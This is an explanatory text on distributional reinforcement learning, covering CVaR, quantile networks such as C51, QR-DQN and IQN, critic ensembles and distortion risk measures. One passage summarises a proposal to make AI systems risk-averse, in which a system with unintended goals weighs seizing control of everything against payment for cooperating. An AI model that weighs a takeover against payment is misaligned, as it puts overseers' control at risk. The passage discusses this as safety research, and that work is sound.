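# Applying risk measures at decision time with distributional value functions

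## Return distributions and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most agents learn to predict the average total reward that each action will bring, and take the action with the highest average. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent instead predicts the whole range of possible totals and their probabilities. Designers can then make the agent more cautious without changing its predictions, by adding a fixed rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight when it ranks its actions.

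Caution of this kind is attractive because an engineer can inspect the rule and, at least in principle, adjust it without retraining the agent. It is less clear whether caution that sits in the rule survives later training, since developers may go on training a cautious agent for ordinary performance, which usually means average reward.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each step the agent is in some state s, a description of its situation, and chooses an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, both of which may depend on chance. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and battery charge, the action might be a motor command, and the reward might be a positive number for delivering a parcel and a large negative number for a collision. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

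The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some point onward. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so that

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

The ordinary value function, Q(s,a), is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. The critic is the learned network that predicts returns, and the continuation policy is the policy assumed for all later steps in those predictions. An action's value depends on the continuation policy. For example, the value of driving onto a narrow bridge depends on how steadily the robot will steer once it is there.

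Richard Bellman, whose equations underlie most of reinforcement learning, described ranking policies by an average as fairly unanimously accepted in 1957. Bellemare (2023) quotes the passage in his lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

### The return as a random quantity

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two actions can have the same average return but very different risks. Distributional methods therefore model the random return Z(s,a). A distributional critic is a network that predicts the probability distribution of Z(s,a), called the return distribution. The average of Z(s,a) is still Q(s,a), so this change loses no information.

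*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that the return distribution is fundamentally important. Earlier researchers had used it for specific purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour. The paper's algorithm reached state-of-the-art scores on Atari games, but it and its first successors still chose actions by the mean of the distribution. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) then examined how an agent could use the rest of the distribution.

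A small example is enough to show the possibilities. An agent faces a single choice between two actions:

- the safe action pays 4 for certain;
- the risky action pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2.

The average return of the risky action is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

The quantile function, F⁻¹(τ), is a convenient way to describe such a distribution. Suppose we arrange the outcomes from worst to best along a line of length one, giving each a width equal to its probability. The quantile level τ is a position on this line, and the τ-quantile is the return at that position. (Formally, it is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least τ.) For the risky action, the quantile function is −10 up to τ = 0.2 and 10 beyond it. For the safe action, it is 4 everywhere. The average of the quantile function over the line is the mean return. Networks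 can learn the function from experience by quantile regression.

The spread in a return distribution comes from chance in the environment and in the agent's policy. Dabney and colleagues call this intrinsic uncertainty and separate it from parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the critic's estimates are right. A rule that weighs bad outcomes more heavily protects only against intrinsic uncertainty. If a critic was trained on too few collisions and predicts none, the rule can't account for them.

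### Conditional value at risk

A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by average return alone, so it prefers the risky action, which averages 6, to the safe one, which averages 4. A risk-averse agent will give up some average return to avoid bad outcomes. The odds alone do not determine which attitude an agent should have. Bellemare illustrates this with a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, in which well-fed birds and hungry birds had opposite preferences between a fixed amount of food and a fifty-fifty gamble.

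One widely used measure of risk is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In terms of the quantile function, it is the average height over the left-hand part of the line, from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, recommend a family of measures that includes CVaR and has the mean and the worst case as its extremes. They work with costs, where high values are bad, so their CVaR averages the upper tail. For returns, where low values are bad, CVaR averages the lower tail.

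At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of the risky action's outcomes in the example consists of the 0.2 probability at −10 and 0.05 of the probability at 10. The risky action's CVaR is the average of these outcomes, (0.2 × (−10) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.25 = −6. The safe action's CVaR is 4 at every level, so an agent that ranks actions by CVaR at α = 0.25 chooses the safe action.

For a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the average of the returns below the α-quantile, as Lim and Malik (2022) note in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. This common shortcut gives the wrong answer here. The 0.25-quantile of the risky action is 10. The average of the returns strictly below 10 is −10, and the average of those at or below 10 is 6, but the CVaR is −6. The exact calculation includes only as much of the probability at 10 as is needed to complete the worst quarter. Oliveira (2026),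 in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, gives a similar case with losses of 0, 10 and 50, whose probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The exact average over the worst tenth is 30, while the average of all losses of 10 or more is 20.

The general definition that Lim and Malik use handles lumps automatically:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[(s − Z)₊] }

Here (s − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold s, or zero if it does not fall short. The maximum occurs when s is the α-quantile. For the risky action and any α above 0.2, that quantile is 10. The return falls short of 10 by 20, with probability 0.2, so the expected shortfall below the threshold is 4 and

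CVaR_α = 10 − 4/α.

When α is 0.2 or less, every outcome in the worst fraction is −10. The risky action matches the safe one when 10 − 4/α = 4, which gives α = 2/3.

| Level α | CVaR of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | −10 | safe |
| 0.25 | −6 | safe |
| 0.5 | 2 | safe |
| 2/3 | 4 | either |
| 0.8 | 5 | risky |
| 1 | 6 | risky |

The agent could instead use the quantile itself, known in finance as value at risk, which is simpler than CVaR but does not measure how bad the tail is. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the 0.25-quantile of the risky action would still be 10, whereas its CVaR at that level would drop from −6 to −798. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, which studies CVaR under another name, also notes that several tail measures can react sharply to small changes in the level when individual outcomes have positive probability. In the example,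 the quantile jumps from −10 to 10 as α passes 0.2, while CVaR rises continuously from −10. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee changed its banking guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

### Caution in the weights and caution in the rule

When an agent declines the gamble, its choice alone does not show where the caution comes from. Training may have adjusted the network's weights, the numbers it learns, so that the network favours the safe action without a separate step for risk. Or the weights may hold only a prediction of the returns (−10 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.8), from which a separate risk rule computes CVaR at level 0.25. In the second case, an engineer could make the agent take the gamble by replacing CVaR with the mean, without changing the network.

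Action selection and value learning are not always fully separate. In the method of Dabney and colleagues, for instance, the risk measure directly changes only how the agent picks actions, but the critic's training targets assume that the agent will keep following the resulting cautious policy.

Recent work on language models mostly trains caution into the weights. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open-weight models to behave as though such a description were always present. They also tried placing the description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and noted that it offers no protection if the prompt is dropped. A risk rule applied at decision time has the same weakness, because it stops working if an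 operator removes it. However, after training, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which the researchers had not aimed for.

Some commercial systems are already cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports their risk premium, which is roughly the share of a gamble's expected value that a model will give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it was about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. This caution might come from human patterns in the training data or from later alignment training, but the evidence does not show which.

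### Why it matters whether the caution lasts

One reason to account for risk is robot safety. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to learn that an autonomous car does not crash on average. They add that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. A CVaR level between the mean and the worst case is a plausible compromise, and they can imagine regulators requiring approved risk measures. Such approval would be of little use if the caution that the regulator had examined were lost unnoticed in the next round of training, perhaps for faster trips.

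Another motive comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that companies should train advanced AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is a safeguard in case a system turns out to have goals that its developers did not intend. If a system with unintended goals were risk-neutral and thought it had a 50% chance of seizing control of everything, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it cooperative. A sufficiently risk-averse system would settle for far less. In the paper's worked example, a payment of about $394 is enough, even if the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will pay.

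This is a different form of risk aversion from CVaR. Forethought recommends a utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), in which each extra dollar of wealth w adds less utility than the one before, and the worked example sets a at 0.01. An agent with this function can choose differently depending on the size of the stakes. If the payoffs in the safe/risky example are in dollars, the agent values the gamble at about $5.67 and takes it over the safe $4. If every payoff is ten times larger, it values the gamble at about $17.70 and takes the safe $40 instead. A CVaR agent makes the same choice at both scales. The proposal therefore gives a reason to care about durable caution, but doesn't particularly support CVaR.

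It depends heavily on whether caution learned from the modest gambles developers can offer in training carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, and Forethought describes the transfer as substantial though imperfect. Thornley and MacAskill also concede that training frontier models may itself push towards ambition, by which they mean placing high utility on large quantities of resources.

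In the safe/risky example, an agent that follows CVaR at level 0.25 collects 4 each time, while a risk-neutral agent collects 6 on average. Training for average return therefore favours removing the agent's caution, which would raise its average by 2. The risk rule has no weights of its own for training to alter, but its choices depend on the distribution the critic predicts. Prediction training updates the critic only to make that distribution accurate. Return training through the rule instead adjusts the critic's weights by the gradient of average return, passed back through the rule. In principle, this could distort the predicted distribution until the unchanged rule ranks the gamble first.

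## How a quantile network learns a return distribution

An agent never observes a return distribution directly. Each action gives it one reward and one next state, and it usually has to update its critic long before it knows the full return. Distributional methods therefore build each step's prediction from the next step's, as ordinary value learning does with average returns.

### The distributional Bellman equation

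The ordinary Bellman equation states that an action's average return is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average return from the next step. The distributional version drops the averages:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′)

Here S′ is the next state and A′ is the action that the continuation policy chooses there. Bellemare and colleagues identify three sources of randomness on the right-hand side: the reward, the move to the next state and action, and the return that follows.

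The D above the equals sign means equality in distribution. Both sides take the same values with the same probabilities, but they need not be equal on any particular occasion. For example, two fair coins have the same distribution even when one lands heads and the other tails.

Suppose an agent is one step away from the gamble of the running example, which pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The step pays nothing, γ is 0.9, and the continuation policy takes the gamble. The return is then 9 with probability 0.8 and −9 with probability 0.2. A reward for the step would shift both outcomes by the same amount. If the continuation policy took the safe action instead, the return would be 3.6 for certain.

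An algorithm can learn from the equation by guessing a return distribution for every state and action, then repeatedly replacing each guess with the right-hand side, computed from the current guesses. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, this converges to the true distributions. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two quantile functions. For example, the gap between the safe and the risky action is 14 over the worst fifth of outcomes and 6 over the rest, so the distance is 7.6. Each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error across all states and actions by γ or less.

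The guarantee fails when the policy changes as the agent learns. The means still converge, but the distributions may not. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so an agent that compares averages can switch between them forever, and the distribution it predicts for the preceding step switches too. This is harmless if the agent uses only the mean, but an agent using a risk rule would apply it to a different distribution after every switch.

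### Fixed returns with learned probabilities

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so its designers have to choose how to represent one. Bellemare and colleagues fixed the possible returns in advance and trained the network to predict their probabilities. Their agent, C51, is named for its 51 return values, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.

Updated returns rarely match these values exactly. In the example, 9 lies midway between 8.8 and 9.2, so the algorithm gives each of them half of the 0.8 probability. It splits the 0.2 probability of −9 between −9.2 and −8.8 in the same way. The network then learns to predict these probabilities as it would in a classification problem with 51 classes. Splitting keeps the mean at 5.4 but makes the returns look slightly more spread out than they are, a trade-off that Dabney and colleagues point out.

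The fixed range is a more serious problem for a cautious agent. C51 treats any return below −10 as −10, so if the bad outcome of the gamble were −1,000, CVaR at level 0.25 would come out as −6 instead of −798. The C51 code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also needs a special case for returns that land exactly on one of the fixed values, because the usual formula gives both neighbours a weight of zero. Clamping moves every return outside the range to an end value, so a program without the special case would drop the worst outcomes.

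### Fixed quantile levels with learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It modifies DQN, an earlier agent that learned to play Atari games by predicting average returns. The modified agent, QR-DQN, outputs N returns for each action, each representing an equal share, 1/N, of the probability. With N = 5, each return represents one fifth of the outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and is trained to match the quantile in the middle of that fifth, so the quantile levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

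For the gamble, the correct outputs are −10, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which reproduce the distribution exactly. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the correct outputs are −10, 10, 10 and 10. The critic then assigns the loss a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.2. The estimated mean is 5 instead of 6, and the estimated CVaR at level 0.25 is −10 instead of −6, even though every quantile is correct. A larger N reduces this error.

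The design needs no preset range, so a return of −1,000 causes no difficulty. It also has a firmer theoretical basis than C51. The middle levels minimise the Wasserstein distance to the target distribution. For a fixed policy, the repeated updates still converge, but only to an approximation of the true distributions.

A test of the method used a small grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, where wind and random slips affected how long the agent took to reach its goal. A set of 1,000 simulated runs provided an estimate of the true return distribution. Over 10,000 training episodes, the distribution learned with 32 quantiles approached this estimate, as the theory predicted.

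### Why the loss settles at the true quantile

Suppose the network's estimate of the τ-quantile is q and the return turns out to be z. The quantile regression loss, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in statistics in 1978, is

- τ(z − q) if z is at or above q;
- (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below q.

In compact form, with u = z − q, this is ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u<0}), where 1{u<0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, an outcome below the estimate costs nine times as much per unit of error as an outcome above it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes the weights in the same way. (A sentence in the QR-DQN paper attaches them to the wrong sides, but the paper's formula is correct.)

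The weights must be unequal because, if errors in both directions counted equally, every estimate would settle at the median. For the gamble the median is 10, so the estimates would no longer include the possible loss.

To find where an estimate does settle, consider how the average loss changes as q rises. An outcome at or above q contributes a slope of −τ, and an outcome below q contributes 1 − τ. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

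(1 − τ) P(Z < q) − τ P(Z ≥ q) = P(Z < q) − τ.

Training moves q against the slope of the loss. The slope is negative when less than a fraction τ of outcomes fall below q, so q rises, and it is positive when more than that fraction do, so q falls. q stops at the τ-quantile, where a fraction τ of outcomes lies below it. If the fraction jumps past τ without equalling it, q stops at the jump.

For the gamble, P(Z < q) is 0.2 whenever q lies strictly between −10 and 10:

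| Level τ | Slope between −10 and 10 | Where q settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | anywhere from −10 to 10 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 10 |

At τ = 0.1, ten typical outcomes include eight wins, which each raise the estimate by 0.1 of a step, and two losses, which each lower it by 0.9, so the estimate falls by one full step overall. If the estimate drops below −10, every outcome is above it, so the slope becomes −0.1 and the estimate moves back up.

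The size of each update does not depend on how far the outcome is from the estimate. If the estimate starts near zero, an outcome of −1,000 lowers it no more than an outcome of −10 does, so it may need many updates to reach a distant tail.

Nor does the push shrink as the estimate approaches its target. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this abrupt behaviour near zero could harm the training of neural networks, so they also tried a smoothed version based on the Huber loss:

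- L_κ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ;
- L_κ(u) = κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise.

The quantile Huber loss, in the form that the later IQN paper uses, is

ρ_τ^κ(u) = |τ − 1{u<0}| L_κ(u)/κ.

For errors larger than κ, the quantile Huber loss pushes the estimate as hard as the ordinary quantile loss does. For smaller errors, the push shrinks in proportion to the error, which makes training smoother but shifts the estimate slightly. With κ = 1, the 0.1-quantile estimate for the gamble settles at about −9.56. The losing outcome of −10 is then only 0.44 away, so its downward push has shrunk to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.44, which balances the upward push of 0.8 × 0.1 from the wins. The shift is small here, but it makes the predicted tail look better than the real one.

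### One update of an implicit quantile network

QR-DQN estimates each action's return at N fixed quantile levels. The implicit quantile network (IQN), which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the level τ as an input and outputs the corresponding return for each action. A single network can therefore estimate the return at any level, and its precision depends on its size and training rather than on a fixed grid of levels.

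The network first turns the state, such as a few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers ψ(s). It must also combine the state with τ, which is only a single number. The network therefore expands τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. At τ = 0.5 the first five are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1, while at τ = 0.25 they are about 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1. The high-frequency cosines differ noticeably even for levels that are close together. A learned layer converts the cosines into a second list, φ(τ), of the same length as ψ(s):

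φ_j(τ) = ReLU( Σᵢ cos(πiτ) w_ij + b_j )

The network learns the weights w and offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the level affects how it uses every feature of the state. Its final layers convert the product into one return per action.

An update then proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a recorded step from memory, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.
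2. It selects the next action a′ with the continuation policy.
3. It draws N random levels τᵢ for the current prediction and N′ separate random levels τ′ⱼ for the target, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. It computes an error for every pair, δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z_τ′ⱼ(s′,a′) − Z_τᵢ(s,a).
5. It applies the quantile Huber loss at level τᵢ to each error, averages over the targets, and adds up the results for the N current levels.
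6. It adjusts the weights to reduce this total, treating the targets as fixed.

Each random level in the target is a position in the ranking of returns from worst to best, so it yields one possible future return. The algorithm compares every current estimate with every target because a level in one distribution does not generally match the same level in the other. For instance, if an action may lead to a good or a bad state, the lowest tenth of its returns may come entirely from the bad state.

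Suppose the agent is again one step before the gamble, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward. The network already predicts the gamble's returns correctly, and one of the two target levels falls in the fifth of the distribution where the gamble loses, so the targets are −9 and 9. The network's estimates for the current state, −5 at level 0.1 and 4 at level 0.6, are still wrong.

| Current estimate | Error against −9 | Error against 9 | Average push |
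|---|---|---|---|
| −5 at level 0.1 | −4 | 14 | −0.4 |
| 4 at level 0.6 | −13 | 5 | +0.1 |

With κ = 1, every error is large enough that the push depends only on the error's sign and the quantile level. At level 0.1, the pushes are −0.9 and +0.1, which average −0.4, so the estimate moves down towards −9. At level 0.6, they are −0.4 and +0.6, which average +0.1, so the estimate moves up towards 9. This sample of two targets overstates the chance of losing. Over many updates, one target in five would be −9, and the average pushes would be −0.1 at level 0.1 and +0.4 at level 0.6.

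Dabney and colleagues tried sample sizes of 1, 8, 32 and 64 on six Atari games. More current levels sped up early learning, while more than eight target levels made little difference in the long run, and eight of each gave most of the benefit.

### Results on Atari games

Researchers first judged these methods by their scores on 57 Atari games. The table gives these scores as percentages of a human baseline. Each figure comes from the IQN paper and is an average of one agent's best scores.

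| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% |

The original QR-DQN paper reported a mean of 915% and a median of 211% with the Huber version, and a mean of 881% and a median of 199% with the ordinary quantile loss. The lower figures in the table average three training runs. Rainbow, which combined C51 with several other improvements, scored higher than IQN, with a mean of 1189% and a median of 230%.

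A few games can dominate the mean. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1010% for C51, because some episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. They later corrected the mean to 701%, and the median did not change.

All the agents in the table chose actions by average return, so the gains did not come from caution. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons why predicting a distribution might help, including that the network learns from a richer set of predictions. In Space Invaders, for example, C51 assigned a large probability to a return of zero for actions that would soon lose the game, instead of merging defeat and survival into one average. But the scores are only indirect evidence of how accurate the predicted distributions are, and they provide very little evidence about the rare bad outcomes that matter for CVaR.

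### A loss that rewards accuracy

For a cautious agent, the most important property of the quantile loss is that it rewards accurate predictions rather than high returns. The network therefore cannot reduce its loss by overestimating or underestimating the gamble's return at a given quantile level. At level 0.1, the correct estimate for the gamble is −10, which has an average loss of 1.6. The average loss rises to 3.6 for an optimistic estimate of 10 and to 2.6 for a pessimistic estimate of −20.

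The loss also does not depend on which action has the higher average return. A prediction of 4 for the safe action has zero loss at every level, although the gamble earns more on average. Further prediction training on new examples of the same gamble would leave its low quantiles at −10, however much average return the agent gave up by avoiding it.

The critic's accuracy is relative to the continuation policy and the data. If the policy changes, the returns that follow an action may change too, and the critic should learn a different distribution. If the agent stops taking the gamble, it stops generating new data about the gamble's returns. Neither change biases the loss toward high returns, but either can change the critic's predictions.

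### How well the tail is learned

Even an unbiased loss can leave the tail poorly resolved. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with a critic that outputs N equally weighted quantiles. They calculated CVaR at level α as a weighted sum of these quantiles, in which the k-th lowest has the weight

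min(k/(Nα), 1) − min((k − 1)/(Nα), 1).

With 32 quantiles and α = 0.05, the lowest quantile has a weight of 0.625, the second lowest has 0.375 and the other thirty have zero. The agent's estimate of the worst 5% of outcomes therefore depends on only two network outputs, and the second is only partly counted.

A critic can miss rarer disasters entirely if their probability is below its lowest quantile level. With 32 quantiles, that level is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is −192, but an error-free 32-quantile critic would predict 10 at every level, giving a CVaR of 10. With 200 quantiles, the number QR-DQN used on Atari, the two lowest would both be −1,000, giving the correct CVaR of −192.

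IQN avoids the fixed grid, but it still trains on relatively few tail levels. If an update draws eight levels uniformly, the probability that none is below 0.05 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The network can generalize to the tail somewhat from nearby levels, but this is least reliable when the quantile function drops sharply near level 0.

A network may also produce quantiles in the wrong order. The IQN loss does not force the estimate at level 0.1 to be below the estimate at level 0.2, so the estimates can cross. An average over the lowest levels is then not an average over the worst predicted outcomes. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training networks to reproduce the quantile functions of normal distributions with varying means and spreads. In a standard IQN, about 6% of the quantiles crossed, and the average Wasserstein error was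 2.23, which is large given that the median standard deviation in the task was 1.

Yoo and Woo attributed the problem to neural networks' difficulty in learning rapidly varying patterns. To address it, they expanded the inputs into sine and cosine waves with learned frequencies. Expanding only the quantile level almost eliminated crossing but left an error of 2.33, so correctly ordered quantiles can still give an inaccurate distribution. Expanding all the inputs reduced the error to 0.06. The test was a simple regression task and measured error over the whole distribution, so it does not show how large the errors would be in the tail of a trained agent's critic.

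Data can be an even tighter constraint. An outcome with probability 0.01 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent trials. If it is missing from the data, a critic that gives it no probability has the lowest quantile loss because it best fits the agent's experience, and better networks or more quantiles cannot recover the outcome.

### Adding the network's own ignorance

A return distribution describes only the randomness in returns, so a single critic may predict a narrow range of returns for a situation it has never encountered. One way to account for the missing uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a group of critics that start from different random weights and train separately. Their predictions tend to agree in familiar situations, where the data constrain them, and to differ in unfamiliar ones.

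*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used an ensemble of critics to train a small off-road car to drive fast with fewer crashes. Each critic predicted probabilities for fixed returns, as C51 does. The system mixed the critics' distributions into one and applied CVaR to the mixture. Stachowicz and Levine proved that this CVaR is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs, so mixing either adds caution or leaves it unchanged.

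Suppose one critic predicts the gamble correctly and another, which has not learned about the loss, predicts 10 for certain. At level 0.1 their CVaRs are −10 and 10, which average 0. The mixture gives −10 a probability of 0.1, so its CVaR is −10, the same as the first critic's. At level 0.25, the CVaR of the mixture and the average of the separate CVaRs are both 2, so using the mixture is no more cautious than averaging.

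In one simulated rollover, only one ensemble member predicted the failure. The mixture's mean stayed high, but its CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes fell sharply. Over 250,000 steps of simulated training, the full system averaged 69 failures on flat ground and 100 on bumpy ground, compared with 122 and 165 without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble may not account for all of this difference, because that treatment also included a training term that spread out predictions for untried actions. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures during training and a risk-neutral method had four, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

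Yoo and Woo used disagreement among critics differently, in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot try out its actions. They argue that small errors in a return distribution can become large errors in a risk measure, because risk measures weight rare events so heavily. Their method takes the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation that any critic predicts. It then trains the agent against the riskiest distribution that has this mean and standard deviation and lies within a certain distance of the most pessimistic critic's prediction. The more the critics disagree, the larger this distance, so the agent guards against a wider range of errors.

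In simulated currency trading, this method earned an average return of about 557 over the worst half of outcomes, compared with about 454 for a similar agent that trusted its critic's distribution. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied by about 173 across five training runs. In stock trading, where there was less uncertainty, the average return over the worst half of outcomes rose from 30.9 to 31.2, but the average over all outcomes fell from 80.5 to 74.8. The results were more convincing in a simulated drone task, where collisions fell from 14.8% to 11.6% of flights.

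Both approaches depend on some disagreement among the critics. If every critic confidently but wrongly predicts a safe journey, the ensemble will make the same mistake as a single critic.

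## Applying a risk measure when the action is chosen

An agent ranks its actions by a single number for each. A risk-neutral agent uses the plain average of the quantiles, whereas a risk-averse agent gives the low quantiles more weight. An engineer can change this weighting after training, as researchers have done on robots.

### The distorted value

Dabney and colleagues built a risk rule into their IQN agent by changing the quantile levels at which the agent queries the critic. Let Z_τ(s,a) be the critic's estimate of the τ-quantile. A distortion β converts each level between 0 and 1 into another level and keeps the levels in order. The distorted value of an action is the average of its β(τ)-quantile over uniformly distributed τ:

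Q_β(s,a) = E[ Z_β(τ)(s,a) ], with τ ~ U(0,1)

The agent then takes the action with the highest distorted value:

π_β(s) = argmax_a Q_β(s,a)

If β(τ) = τ, the distorted value is the mean return. If β lowers the quantile levels, the distorted value gives more weight to low returns, so risky actions lose value. An action whose return is certain keeps its value under every distortion, because all its quantiles are equal.

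In practice the agent estimates Q_β by sampling:

1. It draws K levels uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. It applies β to each level.
3. It feeds the distorted levels to the network, which outputs K returns for each action.
4. It averages each action's returns and takes the action with the highest average.

In the running example, the safe action pays 4 and the risky action pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent uses CVaR at level 0.25 and draws four quantile levels, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The distortion multiplies each by 0.25, which gives 0.025, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.225. The first three are below 0.2, the risky action's probability of losing, so the network outputs −10 for those three and 10 for the fourth. The average is −5, which is close to the exact CVaR of −6 and well below the safe action's 4.

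Dabney and colleagues used K = 32 throughout and found informally that the number mattered little. However, random levels add some noise to close decisions. Under one of the rules described below, the risky action is worth about 0.7. With 32 random levels, its estimated value would exceed 4 nearly 3% of the time, leading the agent to gamble. Evenly spaced levels avoid this noise. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026), for example, uses the midpoints of equal intervals in its risk calculation. With 32 midpoints, the estimated value of the risky action is always 0.625.

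### Four distortions and their effect on the tails

A distortion affects the value of the risky action only through w, the probability that a distorted level falls in the losing fifth. The distorted value is 10 − 20w, so the agent prefers the safe action whenever w exceeds 0.3. Dabney and colleagues considered four families of distortion, each with a parameter η.

**CVaR** has the simplest formula:

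β(τ) = ητ

Here η is the level written as α in earlier formulas. Every level below η gets 1/η times its normal weight, and the levels above it get none.

**The Wang transform**, which comes from the pricing of financial and insurance risks, is

β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula converts a level into a number of standard deviations from the mean, shifts it by η and converts it back. A negative η makes the agent risk-averse and a positive η makes it risk-seeking. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distorted value is simply μ + ησ, so η = −0.75 deducts three quarters of a standard deviation.

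With η = −0.75, the distorted level is at most 0.2 when Φ⁻¹(τ) − 0.75 is at most Φ⁻¹(0.2), which is about −0.84. This holds when the original level τ is at most Φ(−0.09), or about 0.46. A loss with probability 0.2 therefore gets a weight of about 0.46, and the value of the risky action is 10 − 20 × 0.4635, or about 0.7. The agent takes the safe action, as it would for any η below about −0.32.

Unlike CVaR, the Wang transform gives some weight to the whole upper tail, although the best outcomes count for very little. In the lower tail, the extra weight grows without limit as outcomes become rarer. With η = −0.75, a loss with probability 0.01 counts almost six times as much as in a plain average, and a loss with probability 0.001 counts almost ten times as much.

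**The power distortion** has separate formulas for caution and for risk-seeking:

- β(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)) if η < 0;
- β(τ) = τ^(1/(1+η)) if η ≥ 0.

When η is a whole number, the distorted value is the expected value of the lowest or highest of 1 + |η| independent returns. With η = −2, it is the expected value of the lowest of three. Three independent gambles include at least one loss with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so the risky action is worth about 0.2. With η = 2, the distorted value is the expected value of the highest of three. A negative η reduces the weight of the very best outcomes to zero, but never multiplies the weight of a bad outcome by more than 1 + |η|.

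**Cumulative probability weighting**, or CPW, comes from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles:

β(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η)

With η = 0.71, the value Dabney and colleagues used, β raises low levels and lowers high ones. The distorted levels therefore cluster in the middle, and both tails lose weight. This gives the risky action a value above its mean, so the rule is not cautious.

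The table compares the rules on the risky action. It also shows how they treat a much rarer loss.

| Rule | Weight on a loss with probability 0.2 | Weight on a loss with probability 0.01 | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.010 | 6.0 |
| CVaR, η = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.040 | −6.0 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.46 | 0.057 | 0.7 |
| Power, η = −2 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.2 |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 7.3 |

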